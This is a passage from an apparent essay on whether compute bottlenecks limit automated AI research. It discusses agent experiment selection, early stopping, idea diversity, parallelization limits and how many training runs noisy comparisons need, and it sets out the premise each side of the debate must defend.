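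So better selection replaced 37 to 46 percent of the experiments on two tasks, with the same underlying model proposing the edits. This is the most direct evidence against line 4 in its strict form. However, late in the loop, good judgment depended on a record of earlier experiments, so the agent still needed results but used them better. The count also leaves out the compute used for judging. All the runs were small, with a limit of 30 minutes each on the language-model task, so they do not show whether an agent could judge which small-scale successes will still work at a larger scale.

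Other savings come from avoiding waste. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports up to 2.4 times as much progress per experiment from stopping unpromising runs early. This works even if training is irreducible, because recognizing that a run is doing badly is much easier than predicting exactly where it will end. Bruss and Goldblum (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, found that agents working on tabular data kept fixing the same bugs and often failed to tune hyperparameters even with plenty of compute left. Changing the agents' design, without changing the language model, recovered much of what they wasted. Careless researchers can save a lot in these ways, but the savings run out once they are competent.

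Compute is not always the main limit. In *Athanor* (2026), agents carried out post-training research from start to finish for about $12,000, and the clearest remaining limit was how little their ideas varied. *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that, as of March 2026, agents could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a week of expert work, but that running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that this problem is general, because a second factory doubles the output of goods but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same thing as the first. Running more copies of the same researcher is therefore a poor test of what better researchers could do.

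### What skill can change

Run-to-run noise doesn't depend on who runs the experiment. In the earlier example, separating two recipes whose losses differ by 0.005 took 22 runs of each, or 44 in total, and a better researcher using the same metric would need just as many. But better researchers might need fewer comparisons, because more of their ideas work. If one idea in ten works, finding a good one takes ten comparisons on average, or 440 runs. If one in five works, it takes 220 runs. Even if every idea worked, confirming each one would still take 44 runs.

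Better selection can therefore reduce the number of experiments by at most a factor of ten in this example, and by less when more of the ideas are good. In the late rounds of the logs Ji and Ding studied, 43 percent of edits helped, so knowing in advance exactly which ones would help could have avoided at most 57 percent of the runs.

To reduce the number of runs further, a researcher has to change the test. Pairing the seeds or choosing a less noisy metric helps, and looking for larger effects helps much more. By the same formula, an idea that lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.005 needs a hundredth as many runs, so one run of each recipe is enough. Some questions can be answered without a training run, such as where a running total in FP16 will stop changing or whether a dataset contains many near-duplicates.

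### The premise each side has to defend

Neither side's argument depends on whether training is irreducible. Premise 1 is about how much computation it takes to learn how one run ends, and Ji and Ding's agents saved experiments without predicting the exact result of any of them. Premise 2, that outcomes depend on details nobody can control, means that small effects take many runs to measure, but it hardly matters for large ones.

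Someone who believes that compute will hold back even excellent researchers has to defend a strong form of premise 3, in which important results show up only in runs near the frontier scale and better researchers can't find signs of them in smaller runs. Someone who expects rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips has to show that small runs reveal most of what matters, that more skilled researchers could make them do so, or that enough progress is possible without large experiments.

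Past forecasts support the second position for the final loss and for settings such as the learning rate. The first position is stronger for abilities that small models lack and for failures that appear only at scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments must grow with frontier runs. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials that could narrow the disagreement by measuring how well labor can replace compute, rather than inferring it from four companies' spending.
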